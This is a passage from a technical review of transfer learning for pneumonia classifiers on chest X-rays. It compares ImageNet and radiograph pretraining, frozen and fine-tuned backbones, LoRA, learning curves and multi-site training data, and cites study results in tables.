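Pretraining also helped the weakest networks on CheXpert more than the strongest. Compared with starting from random weights, starting from ImageNet weights raised the lowest AUC from 0.814 to 0.853 and left the highest at 0.866. A network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs did not predict its performance on radiographs.

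### Results on the Guangzhou dataset

CheXpert is more than 40 times the size of the Guangzhou training pool. For a test at the smaller scale, Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, trained ResNet-50 on PneumoniaMNIST, the repackaged copy of the Guangzhou dataset. They used 4,708 labelled images for training and 524 for validation, all shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, and tested on the 624 images of the official test split:

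| Starting weights | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.3% (± 2.5) | 0.935 (± 0.033) |
| ImageNet | 89.4% (± 0.9) | 0.948 (± 0.027) |

Accuracy rises by about 5 points, or 32 more correct answers, but the gain in AUC is smaller than the margin of error on either AUC. ImageNet weights may therefore have improved the classifier's threshold more than its ranking of the images, which would fit the earlier finding that thresholds transfer badly to this test split. The input images also had less than a tenth of the pixels in a standard 224 × 224 image, so the gain could differ at full size.

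Bundele and colleagues also tried pretraining on the Guangzhou radiographs themselves. They used eight self-supervised methods, which train a network on images without labels. Most such methods alter each image in two ways and train the network to produce similar features for both versions. They started each method from random weights, ran it on the training images, and then trained a classifier on the frozen backbone.

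Two of the eight methods reached an accuracy of 91.0%, slightly above the network that started from ImageNet, and the other six scored below that network. The highest AUC was 0.984. Pretraining on a few thousand unlabelled radiographs can therefore work about as well on this test as pretraining on a million labelled photographs, although picking the best of eight results tends to overstate the benefit.

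With labels for only 1% of the images, or about 47, accuracy hardly fell for any of the five methods in the main comparison, and for some it rose. The classifier was also fitted differently in that test. The backbones had still learned from all 4,708 images, so the result does not mean that 47 radiographs are enough.

Across the study's 11 medical datasets, self-supervised backbones that started from ImageNet weights did better on average than those that started from random weights, and the advantage was greatest when labels were scarcest. This suggests pretraining first on photographs and then on unlabelled medical images.

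### Backbones pretrained on radiographs

Several groups have pretrained networks on hundreds of thousands of radiographs and released the weights. A developer with a small dataset can download these as easily as ImageNet weights.

Seelaboyina and Khan (2026), in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It*, compared one of these backbones, EVA-X-S, with five networks pretrained on ImageNet. EVA-X-S was pretrained on about 520,000 unlabelled radiographs by filling in hidden parts of each image. They fine-tuned every network on 77,988 labelled images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested it on another 25,596 from the same collection. No patient appeared in both sets. EVA-X-S had an average AUC of 0.828 over 14 findings, compared with 0.808 for the best ImageNet network, DenseNet121, and 0.814 when the outputs of all five ImageNet networks were averaged.

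EVA-X-S's advantage depended on its fine-tuning settings. When Seelaboyina and Khan replaced its own settings with those they had chosen for the ImageNet networks, its AUC fell to 0.798, below that of DenseNet121, which scored almost the same under both. The networks also differ in design, so the experiment does not show that radiograph pretraining alone produced the lead. The test was internal even at the pretraining stage, because EVA-X-S's pretraining images included NIH radiographs, though not the test images.

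With fewer labels, radiograph pretraining can make a much larger difference. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 21 findings on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, and tested them internally. They used between 5 and 1,000 positive cases per finding, with five normal images for each case, and kept all the backbones frozen. XraySigLIP, pretrained on about a million image-text pairs, beat an ImageNet ResNet-50 on all 20 findings with reported results for both. For pulmonary fibrosis, XraySigLIP's AUC was 0.99, against 0.85 for the ResNet-50.

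RadDINO, another backbone in the same study, was pretrained on 1.2 million medical images, without text. It scored lower than the ImageNet network on three findings, including fluid in the lungs (0.77 against 0.85), so pretraining on medical images evidently does not guarantee a better result.

The ImageNet network may also have been weaker than necessary. Its AUC for a dilated oesophagus was 0.45, worse than guessing, and the learning rate for its new classifier was a fiftieth of the one Roy Choudhury used. Nechaev and colleagues point out that none of the medical backbones had trained on the labels in the test, but they could still have been trained on the images or reports. The 21 findings did not include pneumonia.

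Two broader benchmarks included a pneumonia dataset from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). In *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026), a version of RadDINO outperformed a backbone pretrained on a larger edition of ImageNet on this dataset. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025), BiomedCLIP, a medical backbone, performed best on the RSNA data, but a model trained on photographs outperformed it on the NIH collection.

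### Newer models trained on photographs

That photograph model, DINOv3, learned without labels, unlike the ImageNet networks in most pneumonia papers. Self-supervised models like it can train on far more photographs than people could label. A comparison between "ImageNet" and "medical" pretraining therefore often changes both the images and the learning method.

Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, tested four backbones, all pretrained to predict the features of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. One, I-JEPA, was pretrained on ImageNet photographs and the other three on medical images. The researchers froze the backbones, trained a simple classifier on each using different shares of 78,468 labelled NIH images, and tested the classifiers on other images from the same collection.

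I-JEPA had the highest AUC every time, reaching 0.75 with all the labels, 0.73 with 10% and 0.65 with 1%, which is about 785 images. With 1% of the labels, the medical backbones scored between 0.55 and 0.60. The original weights for one of these, X-WIN, were not public, so the researchers pretrained a substitute on a smaller set of CT scans. All four did poorly for this collection, where fine-tuned ImageNet networks reach about 0.80. The result still shows that a good method of learning from photographs can matter more than having medical images.

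*Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) compared DINOv3 and its predecessor DINOv2 with ordinary ImageNet weights on seven datasets. The six mostly adult datasets each supplied 15,000 to 153,255 images for fine-tuning. At 512 × 512 pixels, DINOv3 raised the AUC of a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, by 0.001 to 0.009 in internal tests. The largest gain was for a vision transformer on the smallest adult dataset, where the AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.903.

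The seventh collection, the most relevant here, contains radiographs of Vietnamese children up to ten years old, with 7,728 images for training and 1,397 for testing, and its labels include pneumonia. The choice of starting weights made no significant difference. At 512 × 512 pixels, every combination of network and weights had an AUC between 0.736 and 0.741. But the test set is small, and the 95% confidence interval for each score extends about 0.02 either way, so a gain like those in most adult collections would have been hard to detect. The study did not include random weights, so its results don't show how much any of the pretraining helped on the children's images.

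### Does pretraining help at other hospitals?

A higher internal score could come from better recognition of disease or from better use of whatever is peculiar to one hospital's images. Only an external test can tell these apart. Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, fine-tuned networks from several starting points on 75,312 NIH images, five times each, and tested them on NIH images and on three outside collections. These are some of the average AUCs for findings that the collections share:

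| Network and starting weights | NIH (internal) | VinDr, Vietnam | PadChest, Spain | CheXpert, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random | 0.778 | 0.779 | 0.848 | 0.689 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.807 | 0.852 | 0.872 | 0.712 |
| ViT-small, random | 0.677 | 0.591 | 0.747 | 0.625 |
| ViT-small, ImageNet | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.873 | 0.725 |
| ViT-small, ImageNet then radiographs | 0.820 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.749 |

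Starting from ImageNet weights helped on every external dataset. ResNet-50 gained between 0.023 and 0.073 externally, compared with 0.029 internally. The vision transformer, ViT-small, gained far more because it performed very badly when trained from random weights.

ImageNet pretraining raised ResNet-50's scores on both NIH and CheXpert images but did not reduce the drop between hospitals. The network scored 0.090 lower on CheXpert than on NIH images when it started from random weights, and 0.096 lower when it started from ImageNet. The size of such gaps also depends on the mix of diseases and the quality of the labels in each collection, which is probably why some networks did better on the Vietnamese and Spanish images than on those from their own source.

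The last row of the table shows a network that Krones pretrained further on 100,000 radiographs from Boston, without using their labels. This raised the internal score by 0.015 and the external scores by 0.024 to 0.107. But when Krones pretrained the same network from random weights on labelled Boston radiographs, it did worse than the ImageNet version on every test. Further pretraining on eye scans or chest CT did not consistently improve on ImageNet.

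Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, also found that pretraining on radiographs gave better results on external data than pretraining on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-18 on NIH labels and tested it on CheXpert. With a frozen backbone, the AUC was 0.82 after ImageNet pretraining and 0.87 after self-supervised pretraining on chest radiographs. When they fine-tuned the last part of the backbone, the AUCs were 0.85 and 0.88. They report single values without the variation between runs, and do not claim that the differences are significant.

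Both studies trained on more than a few thousand radiographs. Bundele and colleagues trained on a few thousand, but tested only on Guangzhou images. The evidence for using ImageNet weights at other hospitals therefore comes from experiments with far more labels than most pneumonia papers have.

The best external evidence at small scale compares ImageNet with synthetic radiographs. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, built a program that generates a chest radiograph from a written description of the findings and the patient's age, sex and race. They pretrained a classifier on 565,000 of these images and then fine-tuned it on between 3,000 and 66,000 real ones from MIMIC-CXR. A second classifier started from ImageNet and trained on the same real images. With all 66,000, the AUCs were:

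| Test images | From ImageNet | From synthetic radiographs |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (internal) | 0.772 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert (external) | 0.700 | 0.732 |
| NIH (external) | 0.661 | 0.726 |
| PadChest (external) | 0.721 | 0.781 |
| VinDr (external) | 0.641 | 0.683 |

The gain from pretraining on synthetic radiographs was larger on all four external datasets than on the internal test. With fewer than 10,000 real images, the classifier pretrained on synthetic radiographs matched or beat the ImageNet-pretrained classifier trained on all 66,000.

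This reduces the number of labels needed to train the final classifier, but the generator that made the synthetic images had itself learned from about 68,000 real radiographs and their reports, all from MIMIC-CXR. Moroianu and colleagues have released the generator and the synthetic images, so other developers can use them without collecting that many radiographs themselves. The order of training also mattered. When the researchers started from ImageNet and mixed real and synthetic images, the internal AUC was 0.770, no better than with real images alone.

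Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that DINOv3, one of the newer models pretrained on photographs, still did better than ImageNet weights at 512 × 512 pixels when tested on X-rays of adults from outside the training hospital.

Pretraining may also affect how much a network relies on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in one dataset but aren't signs of disease. *Source Matters* (2024) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks pretrained on RadImageNet, a large collection of medical scans, by testing them on data with misleading cues such as added noise. According to *Mask of truth* (Sourget et al., 2024), the two kinds of network scored similarly overall, but the ImageNet networks relied more on shortcuts. On X-rays, however, both relied on the noise to a similar extent, while networks that started from random weights appeared more resistant to shortcuts.

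## Should the pretrained network be frozen or fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning the pretrained network usually gives a higher AUC than freezing it, both on the Guangzhou dataset and on larger collections, but it does not always lead to better yes-or-no decisions. Fine-tuning could in theory also harm results at other hospitals, but researchers have hardly tested this on chest radiographs.

### What each choice trains

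ResNet-50 turns an image into 2,048 features. If the developer freezes the backbone, training adjusts only the new classifier. For two classes, a linear classifier has 2 × 2,048 weights and two constants, or 4,098 adjustable numbers. Fine-tuning the whole network adjusts about 23.5 million. With the 4,420 training images in the study by Vangala and colleagues, the frozen network would have about one adjustable number per image, and the fine-tuned network would have more than 5,000.

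A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training images that do not recur in new ones. A fine-tuned network with millions of trainable weights can learn a feature that responds to one child's rib cage and associate it with that child's label. A linear classifier on a frozen backbone can only reweight the features the backbone already computes, so it has much less room to memorise. It can still overfit a very small dataset, because 2,048 features are enough to fit almost any labelling of up to 2,049 images.

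The drawback of freezing is that the network keeps the features it learned for classifying photographs. For a standard input of 224 × 224 pixels, ResNet-50 computes each feature at 49 positions and averages the results. A faint opacity at one position therefore shifts the average by only a forty-ninth of its local effect. Fine-tuning can strengthen the response to opacities enough that it is still detectable after averaging.

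Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, measured this kind of loss by adding small artificial patterns to radiographs and training a linear classifier on frozen features to pick out the altered images. One pattern imitated a hazy opacity by slightly brightening a patch covering 0.4% of the image. For this pattern, the AUC was between 0.51 and 0.59 across five frozen vision transformers and three collections, little better than guessing. The AUC was no higher for a fine mesh pattern, but for the mesh it rose to almost 1 when the classifier received only the features from the altered spot. Those local features contained the mesh signal, but it was lost when the transformers summarised the whole image.

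A ResNet-50 fine-tuned for the task detected even smaller dots, lines and squares in NIH images with an AUC of at least 0.97, while the frozen transformers reached 0.60 at most. Pneumonia usually covers far more than 0.4% of a radiograph, so these results matter most for early or faint disease.

### Results on the Guangzhou dataset

Roy Choudhury trained three pretrained networks both ways and tested them on the random split of the training pool:

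| Network | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.93% | 99.43% |
| DenseNet121 | 94.46% | 98.85% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 90.82% | 96.37% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 5.5 percentage points, or about 29 more of the 523 test images classified correctly. A convolutional network trained from scratch reached 96.37%, which was higher than every frozen network and equal to the fine-tuned EfficientNet-B0. But it classified only ten more images correctly than the frozen DenseNet121, which could be chance, and the study trained each network only once.

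The labels "frozen" and "fine-tuned" are also imprecise here. Fine-tuning updated only the last two blocks of the pretrained network. The frozen networks had 1 to 2 million trainable weights, far more than a linear classifier needs, so the new classifier probably included an extra layer.

Vangala and colleagues made the same comparison for eight networks on the official test split, and fine-tuned all the weights:

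| Network | AUC, frozen | AUC, fine-tuned | Balanced accuracy, frozen | Balanced accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.697 | 0.784 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.846 | 0.909 | 0.747 | 0.768 |
| VGG-16 | 0.906 | 0.957 | 0.777 | 0.801 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.909 | 0.949 | 0.782 | 0.828 |
| Swin-T | 0.950 | 0.969 | 0.821 | 0.809 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.938 | 0.970 | 0.827 | 0.820 |
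| ViT-B/16 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.811 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.835 | 0.775 |

Fine-tuning raised the AUC by 0.044 on average and did not lower it for any of the eight networks. Balanced accuracy rose by only 0.010 on average. It improved for the four networks that had done worst with a frozen backbone and fell for the four that had done best. DenseNet-121 with a frozen backbone had the highest balanced accuracy in the table.

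The results don't show that fine-tuning makes decisions worse. Three of the four drops are smaller than the variation between training runs of the fine-tuned networks, and the study doesn't report this variation for the frozen networks. Fine-tuning improved ranking but not decisions, possibly because the decision threshold transfers badly to this test split.

The two studies' results differ more sharply on training from scratch. The small network that Vangala and colleagues trained from scratch had an AUC of 0.748, below all eight frozen networks, and a balanced accuracy of 0.697, equal to that of the weakest one. Roy Choudhury's network trained from scratch beat the frozen networks. The choice of measure does not explain this difference, because Roy Choudhury's network also had a higher AUC, at 0.992 against 0.977 to 0.985.

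The test images might explain it. A network trained from scratch learns all its features from the training pool, so it can learn to detect any traces that file handling left in the pixels. This would raise its score on a random split but not on the official test split. A frozen backbone can use such traces only if the features it learned from photographs happen to detect them.

This cannot be the full explanation, since fine-tuned networks can also learn such traces, yet they ranked the official test images at least as well as the frozen ones. Of the networks trained from scratch, Roy Choudhury's has 26 million weights and the other has 0.5 million, so the smaller one may have been too weak. The teams also used different augmentation and threshold rules. Scoring the same trained networks on both kinds of test set would separate these explanations, but neither study did so.

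### Can fine-tuning spoil good features?

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue that fine-tuning can damage features that would have worked on images unlike the training set. The new classifier starts with random weights, and its early errors change the backbone as well as the classifier. This alters the features of the training images more than the features of unfamiliar images. The classifier then adapts to the altered features and performs badly on the unfamiliar images.

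The mechanism is easiest to see in a simplified network without non-linear functions, which predicts a number. Its backbone multiplies an image x by a matrix B, and its classifier multiplies the resulting features by weights v. After one training step on image x, the features of another image u change by

2η (y − ŷ)(x · u) v

where η is the learning rate, y the correct answer for x and ŷ the network's current answer. The product x · u measures how much the two images overlap. If u has nothing in common with any training image, its features never change.

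As an invented example of the damage, suppose each image consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is their sum. The pretrained backbone computes one feature, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, so the classifier only has to multiply it by 2. In every training image, x₂ is 0.

With a frozen backbone, training sets the multiplier to 2, and the network is right for every image. If the developer instead fine-tunes everything, with the classifier's multiplier starting at 1, training raises the multiplier to about 1.20 and the backbone's first coefficient to about 0.83. These values give the right answer for every training image. The second coefficient stays at 0.5, because x₂ is zero in every training image. For a new image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the network outputs 0.60 instead of 1.

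Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on ten collections of ordinary photographs, drawings and satellite images. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 83% to 85% on images like those in the training set, but lowered it from 66% to 59% on images that differed systematically from those.

Their remedy is to train the classifier first with the backbone frozen, then fine-tune everything. In the example, the classifier would already be at 2 when fine-tuning began, so no error would be left to distort the backbone. Across the ten collections, this two-step method was 1 point more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points more accurate on shifted ones. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports a similar gain in robustness for text. Roy Choudhury trains the classifier at a higher learning rate than the backbone,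 which is a milder version of the same idea.

The argument for freezing holds only if the pretrained features already suit the task and the new images differ a lot from the training images. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker backbone, or new images that differed very little from the training images, ordinary fine-tuning could do better than freezing. ImageNet features may not suit radiographs. On the official Guangzhou test split, which differs from the training pool, fine-tuning did not lower the AUC of any network. Balanced accuracy fell among the networks with the best frozen results, which would fit the argument, but the falls are too uncertain to support it.

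### Evidence from other hospitals

The closest test on chest radiographs is the ResNet-18 experiment by Bouaziz and colleagues. Fine-tuning the last part of the backbone raised the external AUC by 0.03 after ImageNet pretraining and by 0.01 after pretraining on radiographs, so it helped more where the original features suited radiographs less. But the researchers left most of the backbone frozen, and gains this small may be due to chance.

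Full fine-tuning can also transfer well when training data are plentiful. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of several networks on 153,255 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR. The networks' AUCs on NIH and CheXpert images were only 0.009 to 0.027 below the corresponding internal results. These external tests did not include frozen networks, so they do not show whether freezing would have made the drop smaller.

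In *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025), a chest CT backbone's frozen features had the second-highest AUC in a test across datasets, but fine-tuning the whole network still improved results across the study's tasks. None of these studies tried the classifier-first method on chest radiographs from another hospital, and none trained on only a few thousand images.

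Seelaboyina and Khan cite a 2026 benchmark by Inácio and colleagues that transferred models from adult to children's radiographs. The models' ranking depended partly on how the researchers adapted them, so a result for frozen backbones may not hold for fine-tuned ones.

### Between frozen and fully fine-tuned

Developers can also limit how much the backbone changes by unfreezing only its last blocks, as Roy Choudhury did, or by giving earlier layers lower learning rates. The settings that worked best for EVA-X-S, the radiograph-pretrained network in Seelaboyina and Khan's study, multiplied the learning rate by 0.55 for each layer further from the output, so five layers below the top it was about 5% of the top layer's rate. EVA-X-S did much worse under the other settings, but these also changed the loss, the batch size and the augmentation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the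 lower learning rates.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a table of weights W, the network uses

W + PQ

where P is a tall, narrow table and Q a short, wide one, and training adjusts only these two. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it holds 589,824 weights. With P eight columns wide and Q eight rows high, the correction has 12,288, or about 2% as many. The network can then adjust its features, but only in a few directions.

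This restriction reduces performance on large collections. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on three adult collections, each with at least 77,000 training images. LoRA's AUC was lower in every comparison, by 0.013 to 0.051.

LoRA may outperform full fine-tuning when images are scarce. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Dutt and colleagues compared the methods on HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 skin images. LoRA outperformed full fine-tuning when they used about 80% of the images or fewer, and 80% is still more images than the Guangzhou training pool contains. Training only the network's constants, which is even more restrictive, was better only below 20%. The same summary reports that Teuber and colleagues found the amount of data alone did not explain which method performed better, so the skin-image result may not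 apply to radiographs.

Restricted training had a much higher average AUC than full fine-tuning in one small chest X-ray study, but the models also used the radiologists' reports, so the study provides little evidence about a classifier that works from the radiograph alone. Khan and Siddique (2025), in *Fixed-Budget Parameter-Efficient Training with Frozen Encoders Improves Multimodal Chest X-Ray Classification*, used data from 3,851 patients and removed the names of diseases from the reports. The average AUC over 14 findings was 0.908 with frozen backbones, 0.903 with LoRA and 0.770 with full fine-tuning. A frozen network given only the images reached 0.653. For pneumonia, full fine-tuning had the highest AUC, 0.975 against 0.959 for the frozen version, though the test set contained only 52 cases.

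### Very large frozen backbones

Fine-tuned networks can outperform even a much larger frozen backbone, whose features might be less crude. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues froze a version of DINOv3 with 6.7 billion weights, trained a light classifier on its features, and compared it with fine-tuned networks of under 90 million weights. The frozen network did worse on all seven collections, typically by 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC at 512 × 512 pixels.

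Fine-tuning outperformed freezing just as clearly on the Vietnamese children's radiographs, where the training set was close in size to the Guangzhou pool. The frozen backbone had an AUC of 0.694, more than 0.04 below the weakest fine-tuned network.

DINOv3 learned from photographs, so a large backbone pretrained on radiographs might do better when frozen. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) presents one such model, CheXFound, whose frozen features outperformed those of other backbones on three datasets that differed from its pretraining images. CheXFound also addresses the averaging problem by giving the classifier features from individual parts of the image as well as the overall summary. That comparison was with other backbones, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning CheXFound would have worked better still.

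## How many radiographs are enough, and can augmentation replace them?

A few hundred radiographs can be enough for a good score on other images from the same hospital, but no number of images from one hospital guarantees a good score at another. Many of the published learning curves, which show how performance changes with the amount of training data, were measured only on images from the same source as the training set. Augmentation, the random alteration of training images, produces more images but adds no new patients. Developers have rarely tested its effect at another hospital, and in one of the few comparisons on small datasets, networks did slightly better without it.

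### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve shows how a network's score changes as its training set grows. To draw one, researchers train the same network on random subsets of different sizes and test each version on the same images. The score usually rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Many curves fit the formula

AUC = aN^k + b

where N is the number of training examples. The exponent k is negative, so N^k shrinks towards zero as N grows and the AUC approaches b, the ceiling. The constant a is also negative and sets how far below the ceiling the curve starts.

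Zhang, Tie and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task*, fitted this formula to a network that detects COVID-19 on chest radiographs. They trained it on 100 to 2,000 patients from Henry Ford Health, a group of five hospitals in and around Detroit, and drew ten random samples of patients for each size. From the fitted curve they predicted the AUC for 6,000 patients, then trained on 6,000 to check. The internal test used patients from the same hospitals in a later month, and the other three tests were external:

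| Training patients | Henry Ford (internal) | Valencia, Spain | Wisconsin | MIDRC, several institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.732 | 0.725 | 0.729 | 0.700 |
| 400 | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.779 | 0.747 |
| 2,000 | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.771 |
| 6,000, predicted | 0.819 | 0.811 | 0.813 | 0.786 |
| 6,000, measured | 0.818 | 0.809 | 0.813 | 0.786 |

The exponents k lay between −0.21 and −0.25. For the internal curve, a = −0.36, k = −0.25 and b = 0.86 roughly reproduce the published scores, so the AUC for N patients is about 0.86 − 0.36 × N^−0.25. This gives about 0.81 for 2,000 patients. Halving the remaining distance to the ceiling of 0.86 takes 16 times as many patients, because 16^−0.25 is 0.5. Going from 6,000 patients to 96,000 would raise the AUC only from 0.82 to 0.84.

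The prediction for 6,000 patients was accurate, but the ceiling is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues added a point to the plots by hand, an AUC of 0.5 for a single training patient. Without that point, a curve with k = −0.6 and a ceiling of 0.82 fits the internal scores from 100 to 2,000 patients at least as well. The two curves give similar AUCs at 6,000 patients, 0.819 and 0.815, but only the one with the higher ceiling allows the AUC to rise much further with more patients. A fitted curve can therefore be used to forecast the AUC for three times as much data, but not for a hundred times as much.

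Training on more patients from the same hospitals raised the AUC by almost the same amount on the internal and external test sets, so the gap between them remained. On the MIDRC images, the AUC was 0.03 to 0.04 below the internal result at every training-set size.

The gaps were small partly because of how the researchers chose the images. They took patients with and without COVID-19 from the same hospitals and the same months, so the network could not separate the two groups by their source. They also used a second network to remove radiographs with no visible abnormality from the training and test sets. The results with 100 patients do not apply to a network trained only on photographs, because this one had also been trained on 112,120 NIH radiographs.

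### From 200,000 radiographs to 50 labels

*Assessment of Convolutional Neural Networks for Automated Classification of Chest Radiographs* (Dunnmon, Yi and colleagues, 2018) contains the best-known curve of performance against training set size for chest radiographs. The researchers collected 216,431 radiographs and trained networks to separate normal from abnormal ones. They tested the networks on 533 images held out from this collection and labelled by expert radiologists. The AUC was 0.84 with 2,000 training images, 0.95 with 20,000 and 0.96 with 200,000. The last increase was not statistically significant, which suggests that about 20,000 images were enough for that task on that collection.

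Performance on radiographs from outside the training collections can keep improving beyond 20,000 training images. For pneumothorax (air in the space around the lung), a ResNet-50 trained on NIH and CheXpert radiographs was tested on 525 emergency-department radiographs from outside both collections. Its AUC rose from 0.86 with 20,000 training images to 0.95 with 291,000. Over the same increase, DenseNet-121 rose from 0.85 to 0.93 and EfficientNet from 0.92 to 0.98. Dunnmon and colleagues studied a different task, so the contrast with their curve does not prove that external performance always requires more data. But it does show that a flat internal curve at 20,000 images is not enough reason to stop there.

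Backbones pretrained on radiographs have since reduced the number of labels needed for a new task. Nechaev and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to results from the frozen backbones in their MIMIC-CXR study, which used an internal test. They used results with up to 50 positive cases to forecast how many would bring the AUC to 0.90. For pulmonary fibrosis, or scarring of the lungs, the forecast was 8 positive cases for XraySigLIP and 2,545 for ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. For 16 of the 21 findings, the ResNet-50 forecast was more than a million cases or infinite. They conclude that 50 to 100 positive cases per finding are often enough to predict the final AUC, and in many instances to reach a competitive one.

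Those numbers count only positive cases. With normal images included, a training set with fifty positive cases had 300 images. Some images were duplicated when there weren't enough normal ones.

Some forecasts were also badly wrong. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the curve predicted that XraySigLIP would reach 0.90 with 67 positive cases, but it reached only 0.81 with all the available cases. A shortage of cases probably doesn't explain the gap, since atelectasis is one of the most common findings in MIMIC-CXR. The fitting method may have contributed, because it did not allow a ceiling below 0.8 and so produced curves that were too optimistic for any backbone that could never reach that level.

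### The small Guangzhou curve

Williams and colleagues give a learning curve for the Guangzhou dataset, from a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights:

| Training images per class | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 300 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Using twenty times as many images raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points. Williams and colleagues find this encouraging for small health organisations, which could start with a modest dataset and add to it. They present the table as an illustration, and the differences in it may be mostly chance. On a test set of 400 images, for example, an accuracy of 0.89 would have a margin of error of about 3 points. Another random choice of 50 images per class would also give a somewhat different network.

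Accuracy hardly changed, but sensitivity and specificity changed enough for a clinic to notice. When the training set grew from 50 to 1,000 images per class, the share of pneumonia cases the network missed rose from 2% to 11%, while the share of normal radiographs that raised false alarms fell from 20% to 4%.

The curve comes from testing on images from the same pool as the training images, so its flatness does not show that the dataset is large enough. It shows only that adding more images from that pool barely improves the score on that pool. The score could level off because the network has learned to recognise pneumonia or because it has learned an easy shortcut. Fifty images per class might well be enough to learn a shortcut like the file properties that Vangala and colleagues examined, which predicted the diagnosis only inside the training pool. With thousands more images from the same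 pool, the internal score would stay high, but the shortcut would still not predict the diagnosis in images from elsewhere.

Internal scores also barely change when a network fails on rare cases, and they don't change at all when it would fail on a disease missing from the dataset. If 1% of the test images show an unusual form of pneumonia, misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by only one percentage point.

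Wrong labels can also flatten a learning curve. If a tenth of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reader of radiographs scores about 90%, so a network that has reached 89% appears unable to improve further.

### Patients, hospitals and machines

The number of images is a poor measure of how varied a dataset is. Many of the Guangzhou radiographs are repeat images of the same children, which differ in posture and perhaps in the stage of the illness but show the same anatomy. Another thousand children from Guangzhou would add anatomical variety, but the dataset would still lack another hospital's machines, image processing, patients and labelling habits.

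Even a "single-site" dataset can be more varied than this. Zhang and colleagues' full training collection had 17,537 radiographs from 8,066 patients at five hospitals, taken on machines from at least four manufacturers. This variety may have helped their network in the external tests.

To separate variety from number, Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs*, kept the number of training images at 60,000 and changed how many collections supplied them. Some networks trained on 60,000 images from one collection, and others on 15,000 from each of four. The four-source networks used federated learning, in which each site trains on its own images and shares only the changes to the weights. Every test was external. These are the AUCs for ResNet-50, averaged over six findings, including pneumonia, and a label for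 no abnormality:

| Test collection | One source: weakest to best | Four sources |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr, Vietnam | 0.846 to 0.869 | 0.870 |
| NIH, US | 0.707 to 0.740 | 0.739 |
| CheXpert, US | 0.730 to 0.765 | 0.745 |
| MIMIC-CXR, US | 0.745 to 0.769 | 0.766 |
| PadChest, Spain | 0.804 to 0.824 | 0.828 |

(The table leaves out networks trained on VinDr alone, which had only 15,000 images to offer.)

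In every test, the network trained on four sources outperformed the one trained on the weakest single source by 0.015 to 0.032, but the one trained on the best single source did about as well or better. On CheXpert, a network trained only on MIMIC-CXR outperformed the four-source network by 0.020. This may be because the two collections are similar. Both consist largely of anteroposterior images, in which the X-rays pass from front to back, as they usually do when a patient is too ill to stand.

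Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that the size of the training set matters most for internal results and its diversity for external ones. Their figures support only the narrower claim that mixing sources protects against an unlucky choice of training collection. This still helps, because a developer seldom knows in advance which collection most resembles the hospital that will use the network. *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also found that combining public collections improved external results, while internal results stayed about the same.

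Images from other hospitals can also have conflicting labels. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on all five collections together, the AUC for pneumonia fell from 0.764 to 0.738 on CheXpert's test images but rose from 0.688 to 0.733 on NIH images.

These experiments used tens of thousands of images. For a small pneumonia dataset, the most important choice is whether to collect, say, 5,000 children's radiographs from one hospital or 1,000 from each of five, and no published experiment appears to have compared the two.

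### What augmentation can and cannot add

Developers with few images usually turn to augmentation. Instead of computing the loss on each training image xᵢ, the program computes it on a randomly altered version T(xᵢ), so over many epochs it minimises

L = (1/N) Σᵢ E_T[ℓ(f(T(xᵢ)), yᵢ)]

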